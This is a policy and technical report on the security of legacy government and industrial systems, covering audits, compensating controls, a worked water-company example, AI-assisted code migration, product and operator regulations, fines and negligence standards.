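The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) says that departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Departments rated 63 of these red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would do a lot of harm. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. Horton's *Government defences outpaced by hostile states and criminals* (2025) reports that the count had reached 319 by January 2025, with about a quarter rated red. The number of red-rated systems rose from 63 to roughly 80, though better counting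 may explain some of the increase.

The government's independent security reviews have not checked how well departments protect legacy systems, because many of the measures they cover would not apply to old technology. The National Audit Office concluded that officials lacked detailed information on whether departments had taken precautions such as isolating these systems from the rest of the network. In 2025 DSIT suspended the legacy reports because they burdened departments. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 how much of the problem departments had fixed, the minister replied that no comprehensive account was available (Lloyd, 2026, *Government Departments*). DSIT's plan to collect better data then slipped from June to autumn 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems*.

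The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored the resulting 69 systems and listed the 11 most in need of modernisation. Seven of these had known vulnerabilities. The table gives the two oldest systems and the four that used unsupported hardware or software.

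| Agency | Age in years | Supported | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | 2030 |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Interior | 23 | No | August 2027 |

A system's age is a poor guide to whether anyone still supports it. The two oldest systems run on supported equipment, and their main weakness is that few people still know the programming languages they use. The Environmental Protection Agency's system has vulnerabilities that the agency can fix only by replacing the system.

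Agencies have been slow to modernise these systems. GAO drew up a similar list of ten in 2019, and agencies had finished modernising only three by February 2025. Four of the others reappeared on the 2025 list. A GAO official was still warning about the security risk in November 2026, Siefken and Fadel reported in *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026). Australia has ordered a government-wide stocktake of legacy systems within six months, after an OpenAI agent interacted with a Medicare statistics website, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*.

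All of these audits cover government bodies. A private clinic or a small water company would appear in none of them.

### Why old systems stay in use

Some equipment is allowed to run only software that its maker or a regulator has approved. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, gives medical equipment, building controls and chemical plants as examples. If a hospital installed an ordinary Windows update on its scanner, the scanner could lose its approval for use on patients.

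Industrial machinery also tends to outlast the support for its software. A pump may work for thirty years, but the maker of its controller may stop issuing fixes after ten, drop the product line or go out of business. The owner then has to pay to replace equipment that still works.

Expertise in legacy systems also disappears, and once the last person who understood a program has retired, changing it can seem more dangerous than leaving it alone. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. DSIT found that maintaining legacy systems often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern ones, and cited the tax authority's COBOL contracts.

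Budget decisions make these problems worse. Half of the respondents to DSIT's survey said their organisations frequently moved money for legacy repairs to other projects. The UK's driver licensing agency, for example, put off modernisation to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. By late 2025 the Treasury was watching for such diversions, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

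A sensible investment can look bad in a one-year budget. Suppose replacing a system costs £300,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a £1 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The replacement saves £80,000 a year on average and pays for itself in just under four years. But a manager budgeting for one year sees £300,000 of spending against £80,000 of avoided losses.

Replacement can also go badly wrong. National Savings & Investments, the UK's state savings bank, began to modernise its systems in 2020 without the skills to do it. By 2024 the estimated cost, including running costs, had risen by £1.3 billion to £3.0 billion, with little to show for it, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I’s transformation programme* (2026). In the United States, GAO's *Federal efforts to update old IT are years behind schedule* found that many of 16 critical IT purchases, most of them replacements for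 legacy systems, were at high risk of security, technical or budget problems. An owner who has watched a project like this may reasonably prefer to keep the old system, whose faults are at least known.

### Controlling what reaches the old system

Most compensating controls limit what can reach the old system. Lee points out that this is easier with operational technology than with office computers, because a controller usually exchanges the same kinds of message with the same few machines every day. Lee works for Cisco, which sells some of the products involved. The argument for these controls is based more on how they work than on trials.

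The owner starts with an inventory that records what each device is, what it connects to and who is responsible for it. Monitoring software can identify many legacy systems from their network traffic, which is safer than scanning because some old controllers crash when they receive an unexpected message. Each entry needs a person's name because someone must have the authority to disconnect the device at short notice. An inventory does not stop attacks, and it can miss a device that has its own mobile connection.

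The next step is to take the device off the internet by closing an opening in the firewall or unplugging a modem. This would have closed the route attackers used to reach the French supermarkets' refrigeration controllers, but an intruder on the office network could still reach the device. Some owners also disconnect the device from every other network, which engineers call an air gap. Lee warns that air gaps rarely last, because staff and contractors set up temporary links to move data or fix a fault and then leave them in place.

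Segmentation divides a network so that only chosen machines can reach the legacy system. Suppose an office has a legacy controller and 300 computers, and an intruder has an independent one in 1,000 chance of taking over each computer in a year. If all 300 can reach the controller, the intruder has about a 26% chance of taking over at least one computer with access to it. If only two can, the chance is about 0.2%. The real benefit is smaller, because an intruder on any of the other 298 can try to move to one of those two. The owner should therefore protect those two more carefully than the rest.

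Suppliers still need access to make repairs. With a controlled gateway, an engineer logs in under their own name with MFA, a member of staff approves the session, and the gateway records it and closes it after an hour or two. This can replace the permanent connections that suppliers sometimes set up without the owner knowing. However, malware on the engineer's laptop could also use the approved session, and the gateway is an edge device that needs prompt patching.

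A filter in front of the device can inspect each message and drop any that matches a known way of exploiting a flaw. Security companies call this virtual patching. It partly makes up for the loss of support, because the filter's maker can write a rule for a newly published flaw even if the device's maker never writes a patch. The filter may miss an attack that nobody has described yet, and it often can't read encrypted messages. It may also pass a harmful command that looks normal, such as an instruction from the operator's own computer to stop a pump.

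If a device needs only a few kinds of message, its owner can permit those and block everything else. This also protects against many undiscovered flaws, but a mistake in the rules could block a command that the plant needs.

Regular traffic also makes monitoring easier. A new machine that contacts a pump controller at 3 a.m. justifies a phone call, whereas a new connection at that hour on an office network might mean nothing. Monitoring is much less likely to catch an intruder who works through the operator's computer during the day.

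Finally, staff need a rehearsed way to disconnect the system and carry on by hand. This limits the harm from attacks that get past all other defences, but it cannot recover stolen data or repair a burst pipe. Few organisations have enough people to work by hand for long. DSIT found that many public bodies either lacked adequate incident plans or practised them too rarely.

### A water company's pump controller

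A hypothetical water company supplies 9,000 people from a tank on a hill. The pumps that fill the tank run on a controller its maker stopped supporting in 2019. Years ago a contractor attached a modem so engineers could check the pumps from home.

| Date | Step | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | The operations manager finds the controller and modem, and becomes their named owner | Anyone on the internet can still reach the controller |
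| 8 December | The manager saves the controller's program, compares it with the last approved copy and unplugs the modem | An intruder comes through the office network |
| 18 December | The company lets only the operator's computer and a data recorder connect to the controller | An intruder takes over one of those machines |
| 29 January 2027 | The contractor starts using a gateway, with approval for each visit | The contractor's laptop carries malware |
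| 26 February | Filtering and alerts begin, after three weeks of only recording traffic | The attack is new, or nobody answers the alert |
| 16 March | Staff disconnect the controller and run the pumps by hand | An attack does damage before staff arrive |
| 30 November | A new controller takes over | The new program has faults |
| 31 January 2028 | The company wipes and removes the old controller | The new controller also loses support one day |

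The manager compares the two copies of the program before unplugging the modem because an intruder may already have changed the one on the controller. If the copies differ and nobody can explain why, the company should get help before it relies on the controller again. The drawback of removing the modem is that the contractor has to drive to the site until the gateway is ready. The three weeks of recording show which messages the pumps need, so the filter is less likely to block one of them.

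The company can work out how quickly staff must restart the pumps by hand after an attack. The tank holds 900 cubic metres, and customers use up to 75 cubic metres an hour, so a full tank lasts at least 12 hours. If the pumps stop at 11 p.m. and nobody notices until 7 a.m., staff have four hours to restart them. A practice run that takes five hours would show that the plan doesn't work, perhaps because too few people know how to operate the manual switches. An alarm that phones somebody when the tank falls below half full would give staff more time. It should use a separate sensor, because an intruder could make the controller report a false level.

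An attacker might leave pumps running until a pipe bursts. A mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, would help because nobody can change its setting over a network.

GAO checks whether a modernisation plan includes dates, a description of the work and a decision about what will happen to the old system. That decision is easy to forget, and without it a company may have to defend two controllers instead of one. The manager should also set a date, such as 30 April 2027, by which the board must either approve the funding or formally accept the risk for another year.

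A hospital could protect an old scanner with a network filter that allows only the connections it needs, which might be just those to the archive that stores its images and the system that lists the day's patients. The hospital can usually add the filter without altering the scanner, but it should ask the maker before changing anything on the scanner itself, because of its certification. Nobody can operate a scanner by hand without its computer, so the fallback is an agreement to send urgent patients to another hospital. Staff should rehearse this, including how the images will get back to the doctors who need them.

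### AI as a help with repair and migration

In May 2026 DSIT closed some of its internal AI projects to speed up work on outdated systems, which it called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The department kept testing AI tools that repair old code. An AI model can explain an undocumented program, propose fixes, or translate it into a more widely known language.

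*Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (DSIT, 2026) reports that the tools completed nine months of work in four weeks in a pilot at Defra, the UK's environment department. Defra's staff then carried on without DSIT's help, and DSIT extended the pilots to four more organisations.

That is nearly ten times as fast, but DSIT did not report an error rate. The nine months must be an estimate unless a second team did the same work by hand. Defra had also probably studied its old systems more closely than most organisations have, because it had used a framework for ranking its legacy problems to guide £312 million of investment between 2022 and 2025, as Trendall reported in *Defra strategy DG sets out priorities on tackling ageing IT* (2025).

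An earlier and much larger trial found a far smaller gain. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 UK government bodies used AI coding assistants and saved an average of 56 minutes a day, according to Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. That is about an eighth of a working day. The trial covered programming in general. In September 2025 the government was still only planning to test such tools on legacy systems, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). Newer models and more repetitive work could explain much of the difference between the two results.

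In ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google*, an executive at Harness, which sells software delivery tools, said of the larger trial that engineers still had to edit 85% of the government's AI-generated code. This is the closest thing to an error rate, but engineers also edit code to tidy it or fit local conventions, so the edited code was not necessarily all wrong.

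In a third trial, teams from nine UK government organisations spent a month using AI to scan code that their departments had already published. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, reports that they found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in AI charges, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical ones. The £32 excludes staff time, which may have cost more because people had to check the results and discard false alarms. The centre warned that finding flaws is not the same as fixing them, and reported that AI agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them.

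The same bottleneck affects code repair. Government guidance tells developers to understand AI-written code thoroughly and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line, according to DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. If a model does nine months of work in four weeks, somebody still has to review all of it. Reviewing a COBOL program may require expertise that the organisation has lost.

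POST reports that experts advise caution, because AI cannot modernise legacy software by itself and errors could have severe real-world effects. Testing reduces that danger but does not remove it. Suppose a department translates an old payments program, runs 10,000 randomly chosen past cases through both versions and gets identical answers. The new version could still be wrong in up to about 0.03% of cases, at 95% confidence. If the department makes two million payments a year, that could mean up to about 600 mistakes annually. Running both versions side by side for several months would catch more of them, especially in rare cases such as a payment backdated across a change in the law.

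A faithful translation of an old program can still be insecure. If the original accepts a shared password, a version that behaves identically will too. The owner gains a program that people can maintain on a supported machine, but somebody still has to look for weaknesses in its design.

These tools help most when the owner has the source code, as the tax authority should with programs written for it. The water company bought its controller as a finished product and probably has only the short program that controls when the pumps run. AI could help convert that program for the new controller, and an engineer could test the result on a spare unit before connecting it to a pump. AI is unlikely to produce a safe replacement for the maker's software. A hospital that altered a scanner's software would still need somebody to certify it.

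### Operators without money or staff

All this advice assumes that somebody has time to follow it, but a small water company may have nobody who can. In UK local government, digital and data staff make up only 2% of the workforce, half the benchmark that DSIT uses. A council with 200 employees would have four such people to cover everything from the website to the phones. Central government pays more, but in 2023–24 one in three of its cyber security roles was still vacant or filled by temporary staff.

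The objection applies most strongly to replacement and night-time monitoring, which cost money every year. It applies less to the first steps in the water company's plan. Finding and unplugging the modem took two days and cost almost nothing, apart from the contractor's later journeys. A practice run needs a few staff for a day. An operator that cannot afford a filter can still do both, which would deal with the easiest route in and the worst outcome.

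Free scanning can help owners find vulnerabilities. The UK government extended its vulnerability scanning to local authorities in July 2025 and has promised help with fixing the problems that scanners find. For a council with four technical staff, that help matters more than the scanning, because staff have no more time for repairs when more faults are found. Owners may also be too reassured by a clean result, since internet scans miss anything behind the firewall.

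Several operators can share staff as well as tools. If a security engineer costs £60,000 a year, twelve small water companies could each pay £5,000 for about 18 days of work. In that time, the engineer could build a similar gateway at each site and run the practice sessions, but could not monitor all twelve networks at night. Buying technology together could save more. DSIT found that more than 320 councils negotiated their own technology contracts and that 209 NHS hospital organisations each bought their own infrastructure. Re:State, a think tank, has called for central procurement and a dedicated taskforce on legacy technology, according to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*.

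Government grants can pay for equipment but may leave its upkeep unfunded. Respondents told DSIT that it was easier to get funds for buying things than for running them. A clinic that receives £20,000 for a new firewall and nothing for its upkeep may have an unpatched firewall within a year and an unsupported one within ten. The grant would work better if it covered a cheaper firewall and its maintenance until a fixed replacement date.

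Managed hosting hands much of the daily work to a company that runs the system on its own computers. This suits a council's booking system or a clinic's records, but a pump controller has to stay on site. Moving an old program to the cloud does not modernise it, and DSIT found that most government moves to the cloud had involved little re-engineering.

Hosting also means that one attack can disrupt many organisations. In June 2024 an attack on one pathology supplier led two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. A good supplier will still usually protect a server better than a clinic with no technical staff. The clinic should ask how quickly the supplier installs patches and who answers alerts at night, and keep its own copy of the records it would need to treat patients for a week without the supplier.

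## What laws and regulators require of makers and operators

A clinic can write patching deadlines into its contract with a hosting company, but few owners can negotiate with the companies that make their equipment. The law partly makes up for this by placing duties on makers, who choose a product's factory settings, such as whether each camera has its own password, and decide how long it gets updates. Operators, the organisations that run the product, have separate duties. Only they can install a firewall update or close a login page.

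### Duties on makers

California passed a law on connected devices in 2018, two years after Mirai, effective January 2020. It requires makers to include "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own factory password, or if the user must create a new login before first using it. State and local government lawyers can enforce the law, but owners cannot sue under it.

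The UK's product security regime has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products since 29 April 2024. Each unit's password must be unique or chosen by the user. Makers may not generate unique passwords with a simple counter, because a script would guess "camera0001" and "camera0002" almost as easily as a shared password. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

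The UK rules also require makers to publish the minimum period for which a product will get security updates, but they do not set how long that period must be, so a maker could promise one year and comply. Publishing the period still helps buyers compare products. A £60 camera with two years of updates costs £30 per supported year, while a £100 camera with five years costs £20.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including industrial equipment, although medical devices have separate rules. Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes a duty to provide security by default and by design. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers must then fix flaws for at least five years, unless the product is normally used for less time.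 They must also consider how long the product is expected to last, so five years should not be enough for a pump controller built to last twenty.

The Act's reporting duties are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. These duties apply no matter when the maker first released the product, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

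The reporting duty can help owners of old equipment, because makers must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. But a maker may report a flaw in an old product without having to fix it. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, and an unsupported product may never get one. The attack on French supermarkets came a month after these duties began and used controllers, many of which had no patch.

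Later EU amendments do not appear to have moved either date. After the Commission published guidance in July, Jones Day (2026) still gave December 2027 as the date for most duties, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page confirmed that reporting had begun on time. The proposed Digital Omnibus would let companies send reports required by several EU laws through one channel, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it would not change the deadlines or thresholds. A separate omnibus law on AI links the AI Act's cyber security requirement to the Cyber Resilience Act. That provision has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

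The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm, counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable if its failure to supply a needed security update makes a product unsafe and someone is harmed, even if a hacker contributed to the harm. It is generally not liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

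Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Suppose an attacker uses an unfixed flaw in a new refrigeration controller to warm a cold store. A customer who falls ill from the spoiled food might have a claim against the controller's maker, but the wholesaler could not use the directive to recover the cost of the stock.

### Federal orders in the United States

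CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies. A 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and, as the security company Tenable explains, gave agencies 14 days to fix most newer flaws on it. Of two directives from 2026, one covers flaws that have patches and the other covers devices that no longer receive them.

The directive on patching, issued in June, replaced those fixed deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of each fix by asking four questions:

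- Can anyone on the internet reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it. The check matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

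CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA tried the criteria on one large agency's flaws and found that only 1% needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 flaws would have 100 urgent ones, or about two a week if they arrived evenly over a year. That may be why Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

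Agencies also get a longer deadline if they take the system off the internet, as Tenable points out. This gives them an incentive to take the step that helps old systems most. But the directive does not cover flaws that have no patch, according to the Wiley Rein alert.

The other directive, from February 2026, fills part of that gap by requiring agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists its deadlines:

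| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported devices to a supported version, if one exists |
| May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list of high-risk models they have |
| February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and list all other unsupported ones |
| August 2027 | Remove every unsupported edge device they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a continuing process that finds devices and removes them before support ends |

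The last step would stop agencies from accumulating unsupported firewalls again. But the directive exempts operational technology, so it would not require an agency to replace an old pump controller.

In October 2025, CISA issued an emergency order covering weak settings, known vulnerabilities and legacy systems in network devices made by the US company F5. FedRAMP (2025), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, passed the order on to its suppliers. They had a week to close or protect management pages open to the internet, install patches, and disconnect devices past their end of support.

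Private companies do not have to follow these directives, although CISA encourages them to. The Wiley Rein alert calls the patching deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a standard that every organisation must meet. It also predicts that agencies will start writing the requirements into contracts. A small supplier could then have to meet a three-day deadline even without a new law.

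### European and British duties on operators

The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and food, to take security measures proportionate to their risks. These include handling vulnerabilities, keeping backups, following basic security practices and, where appropriate, using multi-factor authentication. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. EU countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many were late.

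NIS2 mostly covers organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. Food wholesaling is one of its sectors, but a twenty-person wholesaler would usually be too small to be covered. The exemption spares such firms paperwork, but their risk has grown the most as the cost of attacks has fallen.

Britain is still replacing its 2018 regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Many of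 the reforms also need further regulations before they take effect.

Under the Bill, operators would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Reportable incidents would include serious security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. At present, an intruder who gets into a network and waits may never appear in official counts, so the change would give the NCSC a better view of early-stage attacks.

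IT suppliers and data centres would also have to identify and warn affected customers after sending the full report. That could be three days after the supplier discovered the incident, whereas the fastest ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. The warning would help customers change passwords and look for intruders, but it would often come too late to keep them out. Customers may also doubt the warning, because scammers send similar messages asking people to change their passwords. A clinic could agree with its supplier beforehand on a phone number for checking warnings.

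The Lords' National Resilience Committee said in November that the Bill's scope was limited, and called for wider regulation and enough resources to enforce it. Martin (2026) adds in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Bill does not cover most of the public sector. A government cyber official told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

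The government is trying to improve its own systems without putting them under the Bill. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, says that two pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' code. But a department that stopped this work would not face a fine under the Bill.

### Fines and what regulators expected

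Many laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without listing every measure. Decisions in individual cases show what regulators take those words to mean. These four concern operators that lost personal data:

| Organisation | Regulator and year | Sum | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Computer Software | UK Information Commissioner, 2025 | £3.07 million | Incomplete MFA, scanning and patching |
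| Capita | UK Information Commissioner, 2025 | £14 million | Weak limits on administrator accounts, slow response |
| Equifax | US Federal Trade Commission and others, 2019 | At least $575 million | Unpatched known flaw, poorly separated network |
| Healthplex | New York Department of Financial Services, 2025 | $2 million | No MFA on staff email, late reporting |

Advanced supplies software to the NHS and other health services. In August 2022, intruders entered its health and care systems through a customer account without MFA and took data on 79,404 people. For 890 people receiving care at home, the data included details of how to get into their houses. Advanced had installed MFA on many of its systems, but the Information Commissioner expected it to have MFA on all of them.

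Capita, an outsourcing company, lost data on 6.6 million people in March 2023. Its security system raised an alert within ten minutes of the break-in, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, against a company target of one hour. The Commissioner also criticised Capita for failing to separate its most powerful administrator accounts from ordinary ones despite at least three warnings.

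The Capita decision treats prompt response as part of reasonable security, so buying a monitoring system is not enough if nobody acts on the alerts. It also suggests how far ordinary practice has to improve. A response ten times faster than Capita's would still have taken nearly six hours, about twice as long as the fastest ARTEX intrusions.

Of the four, Equifax is the most relevant to legacy systems, because the application its staff missed was in an old part of the network. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Equifax had ordered staff to install a patch but failed to check that they had done so everywhere. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle, most of it for compensation. By the FTC's standard, an organisation needs an inventory that includes even the applications its staff have forgotten.

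Healthplex, which administers dental insurance, moved its staff email to a new service without turning on MFA. An intruder then used a phishing email to get into an employee's account, which held years of old messages.

These penalties are a poor guide to what another organisation would pay. Capita's fine was about £2 per person affected, and Advanced's was about £39. The Commissioner first proposed £45 million for Capita and £6.09 million for Advanced, but reduced both after hearing from the companies and reaching settlements. All four break-ins happened before the current AI frameworks existed, so the decisions show what regulators expected against earlier attackers. Regulators will probably expect at least as much now.

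In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, alleging among other things that some of its camera software had a fixed login with "guest" as both username and password. D-Link settled in 2019, paying no fine but agreeing to run a software security programme for 20 years, with outside assessments every two years for the first ten. The settlement could improve D-Link's later products, but it did not replace the cameras people had already bought.

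### When regulators have cited AI

CISA has gone furthest in using AI-assisted attacks to justify a binding standard. In announcing its patching directive, CISA (2026) said AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, but did not estimate how much AI had already shortened that time. CISA was acting on a risk it expected to grow, which was reasonable because agencies needed six months to prepare.

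In October 2024, New York's financial regulator told banks and insurers to consider AI when carrying out their existing duties, and suggested logins that deepfakes could not defeat, such as physical security keys. The guidance created no new requirements, but if a rule already requires security that matches the risk, a regulator can expect more as the risk grows. The UK's data protection law similarly requires organisations to consider the state of the art, the cost of a measure and the likelihood of harm.

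The British government has cited AI as a reason to strengthen its Bill. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses and reduce AI-driven risks. A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will depend on later regulations and consultation with industry. The amendment mainly concerns learning from incidents and does not yet specify what protection a water company must install.

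No published court judgment seems to have used AI-driven attacks to decide what counts as reasonable security. Insurers already enforce some basic measures through their application forms. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, which had said it used MFA on its systems but used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. The dispute concerned a false answer rather than AI, but it shows that an owner can lose cover over a measure that no law specifically requires.

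### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence about the rules for makers. No published scan seems to compare the number of devices with factory passwords before and after the Californian or British law. One reason is that a scanner can recognise a camera from outside but usually has to log in to find out whether the factory password still works, and logging in without permission is illegal in many countries. Regulators could instead buy and test a random sample of new cameras each year. That would measure whether makers comply, but not how quickly owners replace old cameras.

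Even a fall in shared factory passwords would not prove that a law had worked. Large makers sell the same models in many countries, so a camera in France might have a unique password because of a Californian law. Comparing the two places would then understate the law's effect, because both would improve. Makers may also have changed their products because of bad publicity after Mirai.

Slightly more evidence supports federal patching deadlines. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to fix KEV flaws on time. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines. However, agencies did have to report their progress to CISA, and that pressure may have made a difference.

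But agencies also differ from private companies in their budgets, staff and equipment, so the deadlines may explain only part of the gap. A better test would compare how quickly the same agencies fixed similar flaws inside and outside the catalogue. That would be difficult too, because attackers are already using the flaws in the catalogue, and a careful agency would hurry to fix those even without a deadline.

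The new deadlines have produced no results yet, and the EU's reporting duty is less than three months old. An early rise in reports could mean that attackers were exploiting more flaws or only that makers had started to disclose them.

### Equipment already installed

Most rules for makers apply to products sold after a certain date, so they improve security only as owners replace old equipment. If owners replace a tenth of their original cameras each year, half will still be in use after five years. Industrial controllers can last much longer. The table shows how this affects some of the equipment in the earlier examples, assuming it is in the UK.

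| Equipment | Maker's duty under UK product rules | Operator's duty under UK security law |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's old camera | None | Protect footage of identifiable people |
| Wholesaler's next camera | Unique or user-chosen password, published support period | Protect footage of identifiable people |
| Cold-store PC | None | None specific, unless it puts personal data at risk |
| Pump controller serving 9,000 people | None | None under the 2018 regulations |

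The 2018 regulations do not cover the water company because it serves fewer than 200,000 people, the threshold for drinking-water suppliers. Other laws still require it to supply safe water, but they do not require it to replace or isolate an unsupported controller.

Buying a new product does not always solve the problem either. The water company plans to switch to its new controller on 30 November 2027, eleven days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin, so even a company in the EU could install a new controller that did not have to meet them. These duties would apply to an older product only if someone substantially modified it after the start date. A buyer can avoid this by asking for the same protections in the contract, including a support period that matches the controller's expected life.

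Lawmakers have reasons not to apply product rules to equipment that has already been sold. A maker may no longer have the engineers or tools to update a 2012 controller, and the original price may not have covered fifteen years of support. If the maker has closed, no company is left to carry out an order. Duties on operators can cover old equipment more easily because they depend on what an organisation runs today. The US directive on edge devices shows that a government can set a removal date.

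A federal agency can carry out such an order more easily than a small firm, because Congress can give the agency money for new firewalls, while a wholesaler would have to pay for a new PC and refrigeration program itself. A cheaper rule could require owners to keep unsupported systems off the internet until they replace them. For now, the wholesaler's insurer or a large customer is more likely than a regulator to ask about the cold-store PC.

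## Whether automated attacks make weak defaults less excusable

If an intruder uses the cold-store PC to spoil a warehouse full of food, the wholesaler may have broken no specific rule by keeping the PC, but its customers may still blame the wholesaler. Whether they should depends on what the wholesaler could have known, what a precaution would have cost and who was harmed.

### The argument and who makes it

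The argument for judging owners more strictly has three premises:

- Owners can now foresee that intruders will find and use weak defaults.
- The precautions are well known, and many cost little.
- A break-in also harms people who had no say in how the owner protected the system.

If all three are true, leaving a weak default in place is harder to excuse than it was when each attack took a skilled person's time. Someone who offers an excuse admits that something went wrong but denies deserving full blame, usually because they could not have known or could not have done better. "Nobody would bother to attack us" is an excuse of this kind, and it is less believable when automated attacks take little effort.

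Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has come close to arguing publicly that automated attacks make weak defaults less excusable. Complaining about "tech on the cheap", he said AI lets intruders find weaknesses that organisations have put up with for years. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports his warning that leaders who fail to act will have to account for it when shops run out of food, the lights go out or firms collapse.

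Horne said that "we have collectively got away with" underspending, and ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* quotes him criticising both producers who ship code with significant vulnerabilities and organisations that don't patch or replace old systems. RUSI reported that he had said in June that far too many serious incidents were still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place". He did not claim that AI had created the weaknesses.

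The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover gives the third premise some support. The company reported direct costs of about £196 million, and according to Constantin, the NCSC said the attack contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% that quarter. This suggests that a break-in can cause losses well beyond the victim, but it doesn't establish that a weak default let the attackers in.

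People who have to explain a decision may still have a good explanation for it. To judge whether they do, we need some standard for how much precaution is enough.

### The Learned Hand test

Judge Learned Hand (1947) set out a well-known standard of this kind for US negligence law in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a row of barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their ropes. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, with no good excuse. The court made the barge's owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

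Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, it makes sense to use the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident as P.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $3,000 a year and a break-in would cost $200,000. The precaution saves more than it costs, on average, if it cuts the yearly risk of a break-in by more than 1.5 percentage points. A one-point cut prevents an average loss of $2,000 a year, so the firm may reasonably skip it, but a three-point cut prevents $6,000, so the firm should pay for it.

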